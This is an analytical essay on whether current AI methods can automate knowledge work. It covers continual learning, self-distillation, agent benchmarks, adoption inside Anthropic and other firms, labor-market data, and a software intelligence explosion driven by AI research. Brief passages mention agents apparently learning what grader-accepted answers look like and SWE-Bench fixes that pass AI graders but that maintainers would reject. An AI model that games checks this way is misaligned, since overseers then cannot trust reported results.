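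Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate and have the network learn those rates, so that a new example would barely change most weights. He would also keep adding units with random weights for the network to learn with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these algorithms, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

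### Longer contexts and better notes

Amodei doubts that AI needs an exact equivalent of human learning. He told Patel that pretraining lies between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, and that in-context learning lies between a person's short-term and long-term learning. A model could then lack a kind of learning that people depend on, as long as the kinds it has provide the same abilities.

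He considers longer contexts an engineering problem, because labs have to train models on them and store the cache when serving them. Patel objected that context lengths had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years after GPT-4 Turbo reached 128,000 tokens, and that people found models got worse when given much more. Amodei said this could happen if a lab trained a model on short contexts and then served it with long ones. In the June 2026 essay, Patel took this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it.

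When Patel asked about his video editors, who take months to learn his tastes, Amodei said that an AI could look at his previous interviews, read the audience's reactions, study the history of edits and ask his staff questions. This is a good reply for jobs where past work shows what people prefer. Comparing rough cuts with the final versions, for example, shows a lot of what an editor has learned. Amodei also pointed to programming, where he rarely hears customers complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year, though a codebase is an unusually complete record of past work.

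Other critics think better notes would solve most of Patel's problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested giving the model Patel's earlier rewrites at the start of each session so that he wouldn't have to teach it his style again. Patel had also complained that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues more generally that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not.

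Lambert wrote at Interconnects that continual learning, as Patel describes it, is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He agreed that language models would be hopeless at it without memory features, but expected companies to make those features much better in 2026.

Developers could also retrain models frequently. They can fine-tune a small set of added weights for one customer, which is cheaper than changing the whole model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects labs to start with crude methods, fine-tuning models on data from real jobs every week and eventually every day. A lab could also specialise a model in stages, first for law, then for one country's law, then for one firm.

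Patel doesn't think a model can accumulate skills by writing notes to itself. His view is more convincing for some skills than for others. The tax rule fits in a sentence. An agent that has worked out how to reconcile a messy ledger can save the method as a program and run it every month. Even the macrophage problem might be solved with a few dozen labelled slides that the model looks at each time. It is harder to write down how to tell when a colleague's "fine" means they object, and many jobs involve a lot of judgements like that.

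### Moving a session into the weights

A method called on-policy self-distillation might combine the advantages of context and weights. It uses what a model has learned in context to train the same model without that context:

1. The agent finishes a session in which it has picked up something useful, such as the rule about marketing's figures.
2. A copy of the model that can't see the session, the student, attempts a related task and writes its own answer.
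3. A second copy, the teacher, has the same weights but can see the session. It reads the student's answer and calculates, at each token, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common measure of the difference at each token is

D = Σ p_s log(p_s / p_t)

where p_s and p_t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a possible next token, and the sum runs over all the possibilities. Suppose the student has written that marketing spent €30,000, and the next word is either "including" or "excluding" tax. The student gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the teacher, which has seen the email, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. D is then 1.50. If training moves the student to 0.1 and 0.9, D falls to 0.02. At most other tokens the two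 already agree, so there is little reason to change the weights.

Unlike RLVR, this method doesn't need an automatic check. It also gives more detailed feedback, since a 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 comparisons instead of one score. Patel notes that training the model to reproduce the whole transcript would be a poor alternative, because people don't get better at their jobs by memorising everything that happened each day.

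However, the teacher is only as good as what it learned in the session. If the agent misunderstood the email, training will make the mistake permanent. Another difficulty, Patel points out, is that once the student makes an error, the rest of its answer builds on it, and the teacher's feedback on the rest becomes less useful. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the error onward.

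*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of self-distillation where the teacher sees an expert's demonstration. Models trained this way were more accurate on new tasks and forgot much less than models given ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. A model taught several skills in sequence kept the earlier ones. This is strong evidence that forgetting is manageable, at least when somebody supplies good demonstrations, but an ordinary week at work mixes useful corrections with bad advice and irrelevant messages.

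Other versions give the teacher different information. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes one that gives the teacher the correct answer to a mathematics problem and another that gives it feedback such as error messages. Researchers disagree about how far the approach can go. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that it has limits as a way to keep training a model after release.

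Patel proposes a more speculative method, which he calls "dreaming". A model would build a simulation of its workplace, practise in it and update its weights. His precedent is the game-playing program EfficientZero. After two hours with an Atari game new to both, it would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. An office agent could likewise rehearse on invented ledgers, but it would be much harder to simulate how a department head reacts to a third reminder. Sutton and Javed like the idea of agents building their own simulators, learning in them and correcting them when they turn out to be wrong. But Javed said that nobody has yet built a system that learns a model of its environment using abstractions it has found for itself, and then plans with that model.

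Patel imagines that an early form of continual learning might arrive by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or thumbs down. If the week went well, the lab would distil what the AI had learned into the base model. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person, and that December he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

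Patel expects AI that learns on the job to have enormous effects, because copies working in different jobs could pool what they learn. But he also expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would discover far more than the millionth. Pooling would require employers' consent, and a law firm may not want its clients' affairs to shape a model that its competitors use.

### Experiments on learning after release

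Patel's argument is about how an agent improves over months in the same job. Researchers have mostly tested shorter sequences of tasks, and their results don't show whether an agent would keep improving for that long.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, roughly in order of difficulty, with feedback after each task. In law, finance and healthcare, it compared three conditions using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that started afresh on every task scored 0.469 out of 1 on average. Agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context scored 0.585, and those that could also write and revise a library of reusable instructions scored 0.582.

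Agents improved a good deal over the course of 100 tasks without any change to their weights, as expected from Amodei's argument. The library brought no further improvement on average, though it tended to help on tasks that required an exact answer and hurt on open-ended ones. Agents with a library also kept their history, so the experiment doesn't show how well notes would work alone once the history became too long to keep.

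The improvement varied by field. With a library and its history, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 0.380 to 0.620 in healthcare, but only from 0.731 to 0.738 on office tasks. On healthcare questions with short, fixed answers, it went from 0.321 to 0.857. A jump that large could partly come from learning what form of answer the grader accepts. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) raises another problem, which is that when an agent gets better at a familiar kind of task, practice may have helped it use knowledge it already had from pretraining rather than taught it something new.

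*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 roles. In one, an engineer maintaining an old processor design lists the bug fixes that affect it, tests and adapts them, then writes a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and agents keep their notes throughout, but their weights don't change. Even with a second attempt after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences.

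Those scores understate how well agents do on individual assignments, because a sequence ends when the agent fails one and all the remaining assignments count as failures. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass about 46% of them and complete 24% of the sequences, which is close to what the best system achieved. The assignments also get harder, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning. A second attempt after feedback raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but that mainly measures how well agents correct their current assignment. To find out how much agents learn from earlier assignments, researchers would have to compare them with agents whose notes had been erased.

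One practical advantage of notes over weights is that a company could keep its AI's notes when it switched to a better model, whereas it would have to repeat any fine-tuning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the lessons agents had stored remained useful when researchers gave them to a different model.

Some researchers are changing a model's weights during use. In test-time training, a model adapts its weights to the material in front of it, which is continual learning only if it keeps the changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself. The model received its graded answers, diagnosed its own failures and changed the weights it identified as responsible, without the usual training algorithm. One edit raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points, and its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive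 sessions. In one family of models, only the largest could do this, so the ability may improve with scale. But the model had graded answers to learn from and practice problems on which to test each edit, while Patel's editors got better without either.

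## The case that jobs and organisations set the limit

Patel expects AI to stay out of most jobs until it can learn while doing them. Other researchers think that even very capable AI would change work slowly, because companies, professions and regulators change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative, but they argue that slow human and organisational change will limit its effects more than any lack of capability.

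Kapoor and colleagues wrote the essay to launch a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They reject the idea, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They also reject the opposite assumption that existing professions and rules are fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think analysts should start from this problem and then ask how regulators and companies could test drugs faster.

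Someone who holds this view can still accept that present methods are enough. AI might be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs long before employers let it, and Alexander's "diffusion gap" allows for that. The disagreement comes from two further arguments, that AI can't acquire some of the abilities it needs until organisations are already using it, and that jobs change as AI improves, so what AI has to be able to do keeps changing.

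### Learning inside real organisations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. He debated this with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025).

An agent that books travel has to learn what to do when a fare changes between the search and the payment. Developers have to wait for such failures to happen, and customers may not want agents tested on them. Narayanan thinks programmers won't always have to write a rule for each case, because a model can learn to handle them, but he thinks this learning will often have to take place "within real organizations doing real tasks". He also found research agents more useful than shopping agents, because a shopping agent's mistakes can waste money, while a research agent only writes a report.

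Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument at greater length that month in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Cotra asked whether practice in games, code and simulations might carry over so well that a model would need little real experience. She suggested that after ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. A firm of 1,000 lawyers who each finish ten cases a year would produce 10,000 examples in one year, but would take a thousand years to produce 10 million. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind, or truly convincing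 simulations, would count against his view.

Narayanan and Cotra also explained unreliability differently. Narayanan describes a "capability-reliability gap", in which a model can do a task but fails too often for anyone to depend on it. In 2025 he had seen no evidence that more compute could close the gap without innovations. Cotra suspected that models lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data. Once those reached human level, models might become reliable without years of collecting examples of rare failures.

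The speed limit probably matters less for much office work than for driving or medicine. If an agent makes mistakes in a draft of October's budget report, an analyst can spend some time finding them. But an agent learning to pay invoices or negotiate with suppliers can lose the company money through its mistakes.

### Projects, and jobs that change

The blogger Steve Newman argues that a project is more than a bundle of tasks. Suppose a company moves its budgets to new accounting software. Somebody has to match the old account codes to the new ones, copy three years of records and rewrite the monthly reports. An AI might do each of these tasks correctly. But if Sales and Marketing have been using the same code for different things, the codes have to change, and the records and reports with them. The project also needs somebody to suspect this problem early and decide which department should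 give up its code.

Organisations may not be the obstacle here. Labs could train the skill of suspecting the problem by scoring whole projects, as Mechanize's founders propose. But persuading Sales to give up its code depends partly on authority, which labs can't give a model through training.

Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Narayanan expects job definitions to shift quickly towards whatever AI can't yet do. Workers are already taking on tasks from other occupations. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. For example, a salesperson might explore customer data that would once have gone to an analyst.

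This makes progress hard to measure. Cotra mentioned Newman's proposal to track what share of live problems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are solved by AI instead of people. She said that once AI can solve one kind of problem, people will use it for all problems of that kind, leaving only the problems AI can't solve. Alexander's definition has a similar weakness. By 2034 an AI might be able to do 90% of the accounting jobs of 2026 but only half of those that exist by then, so a forecaster has to say which year's jobs count.

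Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, because a company succeeds by having an edge over its rivals, and an AI provides no edge if every rival can run a copy of it. Cotra accepts this but replies that people might still have to leave strategy to AI, because companies that didn't would lose.

An occupation can also survive after AI has learned to do most of its tasks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need a person to be accountable. Lower costs may increase demand so much that employment in the industry grows. Employment therefore might not fall even if the claim about present methods is true.

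### The cost of review

People have to check much of what AI produces. If AI could instantly do 32 of the 40 hours of work an analyst does each week, the analyst could finish a week's work in the remaining eight hours, so output would rise at most fivefold. But if checking the AI's work takes a quarter as long as doing it used to take, that adds eight hours, so a week's work takes 16 hours and output rises only 2.5-fold.

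In general, if AI does a share p of the hours and review takes a fraction r of the time they used to take, output rises by a factor of

1 / [(1 − p) + p × r]

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If reviewing AI's work takes a quarter of the time people used to spend doing that work, AI doing all the work instead of 80% of it would raise the factor only from 2.5 to 4. If AI still did 80% but review took a tenth of the old time, the factor would be about 3.6.

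Review time depends on both the AI's capability and the organisation using it. A manager can check less when the AI makes fewer mistakes, but a bank may require a person to sign every report however good the AI is. The formula also assumes that extra output is useful. If the board reads one budget report a month, producing five is worth little more than producing one.

### The dispute over diffusion

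Patel suggested to Amodei in February 2026 that "diffusion is cope". He said people blame the time that technology takes to spread when a model can't do something. Patel argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pass the information to its other copies. The employer can also test one copy and then use as many as it likes, whereas every new person is a risk. Companies still hire people all the time and pay them more than $50 trillion a year, and Patel argued that slow diffusion doesn't explain this.

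Amodei agreed that AI hadn't reached the level of a "country of geniuses", and said that everyone in Washington would know if it had. But he called diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, "very real". He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for diffusion. He said large companies adopt Claude Code many months later than startups, even though their developers could start using it just as easily. At a large company, the tool has to pass legal and security checks, and executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million and then plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

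Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence that the second curve is also fast. It grew from about $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. His spending decisions suggest he takes the delay seriously. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after a country of geniuses, or conceivably five. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy, so he was buying less.

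Patel's comparison works best for remote contractors. A company can give a contractor a login and a task on the same day, and it could do the same with an AI that can do everything the contractor does. The comparison is weaker for permanent staff, because employers have spent generations developing contracts, references, insurance and supervision for human workers and have nothing as well established for AI.

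Evidence from workplaces can help show whether weak capability or slow adoption is the main obstacle. If it is weak capability, even eager users with little bureaucracy should need people on most projects. If it is slow adoption, companies that have reorganised around the models should gain much more from them than companies that use the same models but haven't reorganised.

### Anthropic's own workforce

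Anthropic's staff have early access to its models and are strongly encouraged to use them, so slow adoption should matter less there than almost anywhere else. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the study combined personnel records, logs of AI use, output measures, calendars, surveys and hiring scorecards with 17 in-depth interviews.

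The number of code changes each engineer submitted rose about fivefold in six months. To separate the effect of the agents from other changes at the company, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them. After adjusting for differences between individuals and between months, they found that adopters began to produce much more code. They also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Staff deleted or reversed both kinds of code at similar rates over the next 90 days.

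This is good evidence that agents help engineers produce more code without an obvious fall in quality. It doesn't show how much more the company achieved. Engineers also didn't adopt agents at random times, a limitation acknowledged in the study, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Some may have started when they had a project that suited the tool. Amodei warns against treating the amount of code as a measure of productivity. In February he told Patel that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%.

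People's attention was the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. The share of employees' sessions used for "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents or having one agent review another, rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

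Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, but a week has only 168, so they must be leaving most of it unread. At the study's assumed 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, 424 hours of reading is about 8.5 million tokens.

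Slow adoption doesn't explain the bottleneck well, because Anthropic is so keen on agents. Weak capability explains part of it. One engineer complained that the agents ask for help with opening a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger, and a better agent would separate urgent requests from ones that could wait. But even perfect agents would need somebody to tell them what the company wants, which may partly explain the extra meetings. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the 80% figure doesn't mean Anthropic is losing four fifths of its possible output.

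Junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, though Wallstreetcn reports that the company tripled in size over the past year. In an April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. These changes are consistent with AI that can do well-defined tasks but still needs experienced people to choose and supervise them.

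In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said he would change his views substantially if AI companies were rapidly letting their systems act as team leads, handle procurement and move large sums of money. The study describes people directing agents, which gives the agents less authority than that. It also covers only one company, which has a commercial interest in the product and whose employees may be unusually good at using it.

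### Companies that use Claude

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), two thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI, nine had cut outsourcing, and only two had eliminated jobs and dismissed the people who held them.

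The same model was worth more where a company had changed how people worked. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this, and it fits slow adoption better than weak capability as the limit. But the finding rests on people's own accounts, with no comparison to similar companies that left roles unchanged. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, so the counts don't show what is typical of the economy.

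Some of the difficulties were organisational. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week that AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. An employer who looked only at output would have concluded that the AI made no difference. A law firm that used AI to draft documents had to find another way to train its junior lawyers, who now review the drafts with senior colleagues.

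Other problems involved both the model and the way people used it. Interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions sent to the IT department. Huxiu says such a message may take seconds to send and more than ten minutes to decipher. The review formula leaves out this time spent by colleagues because it counts only the time users spend checking their own AI's work. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. A more capable model or a check by the person who requested the forecast might have caught them.

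### Freelance work

Freelance marketplaces are a useful test of Patel's argument, because clients there already buy work from strangers over the internet. To use AI instead, they can just stop posting jobs, without restructuring a department or dismissing anyone.

Clients seem to be posting fewer small jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork, a large freelance platform, told investors that AI was hurting business in contracts worth $500 or less. The data company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings had fallen in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and all postings by 19.1%. A fall that broad could also have causes unrelated to AI, such as clients moving to other platforms.

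Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients may care less about a freelancer's record when both sides can use AI, but they were still hiring people for most of this work more than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

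OpenAI and Upwork studied job postings together, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) reports that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same kind of work and the same month, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days of AI-related contracts.

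These findings are correlations, and the budgets and hours come from different sets of contracts. They show that clients still pay people for large projects that involve AI, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary project AI could do alone. The two companies behind the study also have an interest in showing that AI creates work.

The losses among small jobs suggest that clients replace freelancers quickly when AI can do the whole job. If so, larger projects have more likely survived because AI can't do them well enough than because clients are slow to adopt it, which is what we would expect if Newman's argument about projects is right. Slow adoption could still be part of the reason, since many clients may not know how to get good work out of an agent, or may want someone to blame if the work goes wrong.

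### Employment and pay

By summer 2025, 46% of American adults reported using language models at work, according to a survey cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper analyses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations was stable.

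The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, which suggests that AI was at least part of the cause. The age pattern fits both explanations. Beginners do more of the bounded tasks that AI handles well, so AI with limited capability would affect them first. Slow adoption would also start with junior hiring, because it is easier for a company to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss an experienced employee.

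Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no detectable effect on employment across 321 occupations up to 2025. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because an occupation's total employment can hide a loss of young workers. They also compared occupations where people use Claude heavily with those where they don't, and real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the heavy-use occupations after 2023. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, but they measured wages and jobs, not profits. The slowdown in wages was also largest among the lowest-paid and absent among top earners, which is odd for a technology that mostly does office work, so something else may have caused it.

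In a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, about 3% had lost a job directly to AI between 2023 and 2026, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). Another 6% had moved into roles that AI created, and 9% linked a promotion to AI. Because everyone polled was employed, the 3% excludes people who lost a job to AI and were still looking for work.

Small effects on total employment could reflect weak capability, slow adoption or both. The payroll and wage data also end in 2025, so they don't show the effects of 2026 models. Such figures might also fail to give an early warning. Cotra worries that AI companies will put little effort into office products and use their models mainly to speed up their own research. If so, most of the effect on other people's jobs would come late and suddenly.

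## The case that AI need only automate AI research first

AI labs could also automate knowledge work indirectly. Present methods might never produce a system that can do most knowledge work, but still produce one that can do AI research. Large numbers of automated researchers might then find a learning method that needs far less data, and an AI using that method could learn accounting or law much as a new employee does. Strictly, present methods would not have been enough, because the last step takes new scientific ideas, but this would matter little to office workers if AI supplied those ideas within a year or two.

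*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defends this route against the objection that AI would run short of data. It divides the route into three phases. First, labs keep scaling up present methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI then rapidly improves its own algorithms inside a data centre, with roughly fixed computing power, in a "software intelligence explosion". Finally, AI learns thousands of jobs from data about each one.

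Data could fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. A lab with 1,000 finished budget reports may need 10,000, or may need reports by better accountants. It may also need something that finished reports don't show, such as how an accountant tracked down a missing figure.

### Automating the researchers

The second phase starts at about "AI-human parity", when a lab would make as much progress using only its AIs as it would using only its human researchers without any AI developed after 2020. Forethought guesses that people and AIs together would then do ten times as much intellectual work as people alone. If computing power matters as much as intellectual work, so that software progress rises with the square root of that work, software would improve about three times as fast and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

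Forethought concedes that a shortage of data may delay the first phase. Labs have plenty of code to train on but few records of research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If RL keeps generalising poorly, labs may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job. The indirect route would then start by applying the direct route to one occupation. That is still much less work than covering the whole economy, and the labs already employ the experts.

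Greenblatt argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (August 2026) that AI research is unusually easy to train for. A lab can give a model eight chips and a small network to train, and reward it for reaching a target loss faster. The loss also measures partial progress, whereas a half-finished proof may give no sign of whether it will work. Improvements tend to combine, so four that each speed up training by 20% would together roughly double its speed. Greenblatt expected skill at these small tasks to carry over to full-scale research fairly well, though not amazingly.

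Patel asked Greenblatt whether such training would produce ideas like scaling laws, which came from asking how a model's size and data should grow together. Greenblatt replied that the deepest ideas in machine learning are simple compared with those in mathematics. He thought AI was more likely to lack good intuitions about the details of experiments, which is close to the gap Forethought describes.

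AI already seems to be speeding up research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code. Forethought expects about a doubling at parity. But benchmarks mostly measure well-specified tasks, so the models may have improved more slowly at other work. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

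### Improvement inside the data centre

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to limit the second phase. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Computing power may be a more serious limit. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With fixed computing power, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Some new algorithms show their advantages only in larger training runs, so Forethought accepts that progress might be half as fast if training runs stopped growing. An r of 1.4 would then fall to 0.7, and progress would slow.

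*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the answer depends on how one models research. Extra research labour substitutes well for computing power in its baseline model, but poorly in a model where research depends on experiments at the scale of the largest systems. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that both sides of the debate rely on weak data and assumptions.

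Training data could still fall short in coverage and quality. Today's language models were trained on the original paper about the transformer, the network design most of them use, and on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written such material about the new design. An AI that had matched human researchers might then fall behind them, because a person can learn a new technique from a few papers. Labs could have AI write the missing examples, but this would take computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax".

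High-quality examples would also be harder to get. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than any banker, it will have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one.

Forethought thinks these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one month to go from there to superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they take six months and 1.5 months, so the second is still much faster.

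This assumes the handicap is about the same at each step. In the example, the acceleration would stop only if the second step took more than six times as long as it otherwise would. That is a large margin, but a design far removed from anything people have written about might be much harder for AI to master than a modified transformer. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of this phase.

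### From the data centre to the office

An AI produced by the second phase might know a lot about AI research but very little about how companies close their books. Forethought replies that a trained network transfers poorly to new fields but the algorithm that trained it transfers well. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go by training on each game separately, though a network trained only on chess is no use at Go. The transformer was designed for text and now also works for images, audio and robot control. People use the same brain to learn physics and medicine, but a physicist needs further training to treat patients.

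Automated researchers would therefore look for a better learning algorithm instead of teaching AI every office skill in advance. They could develop it on mathematics and programming, then test how quickly it learns *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government IT systems. If it learned all of these well, Forethought would expect it to learn real jobs too.

The examples from AI are weaker evidence than they seem. Scientific American notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played itself millions of times. It could do this because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Transformers needed large new datasets to learn about images and audio. These cases show that one algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can learn each field from little data. Human learning shows that this is possible, but the human ability to learn evolved in the real world.

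Even an AI that learns efficiently needs something to learn from. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years of experience (1,000 × 4 months is about 333 years). But all the recordings would cover the same four months. If accountants recorded their work from March to June, many would not be recorded preparing the year-end accounts, and the recordings wouldn't show a budget decision going wrong a year later.

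The sum is also useful only if the second phase succeeds. If AI still needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person, which is the low end of today's ratio for text, it would learn about as much from 333 years of experience as a person learns in a day.

Employers might refuse to provide the recordings. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay them with shares, or fine-tune a model on each company's data for that company's exclusive use. But its own example shows how a deal could fail. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5 and the company that refused captures $4, because the others need it. When all three sell, at least one of them must get $3 or less, so it would earn more by refusing. Forethought still guesses that, in competitive industries,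 AI will learn to do most work within a year of the second phase.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI can't become good at most work from inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed thinks an isolated AI would get better at its own tests without getting better at the work they represent. He points out that on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept.

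Reed thinks that skills come from practice, and that for most jobs no record of practice exists. Programmers put their work online, whereas most other professionals only describe theirs. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", which is a round of startup funding. Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares training on descriptions of work to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. He argues that better sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data.

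That is true when the AI leaves the data centre, but it needn't stay true for long. A new employee also starts with no experience of the company but soon gains some. Forethought's plan is to collect records after the second phase, when a few would be enough. Reed accepts that labs could pay workers to wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and expensive. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he suggests that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, labs would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks such delays could add several years. Reed and Forethought agree that AI needs data from real workplaces, but disagree about how much it needs and how quickly labs could get it.

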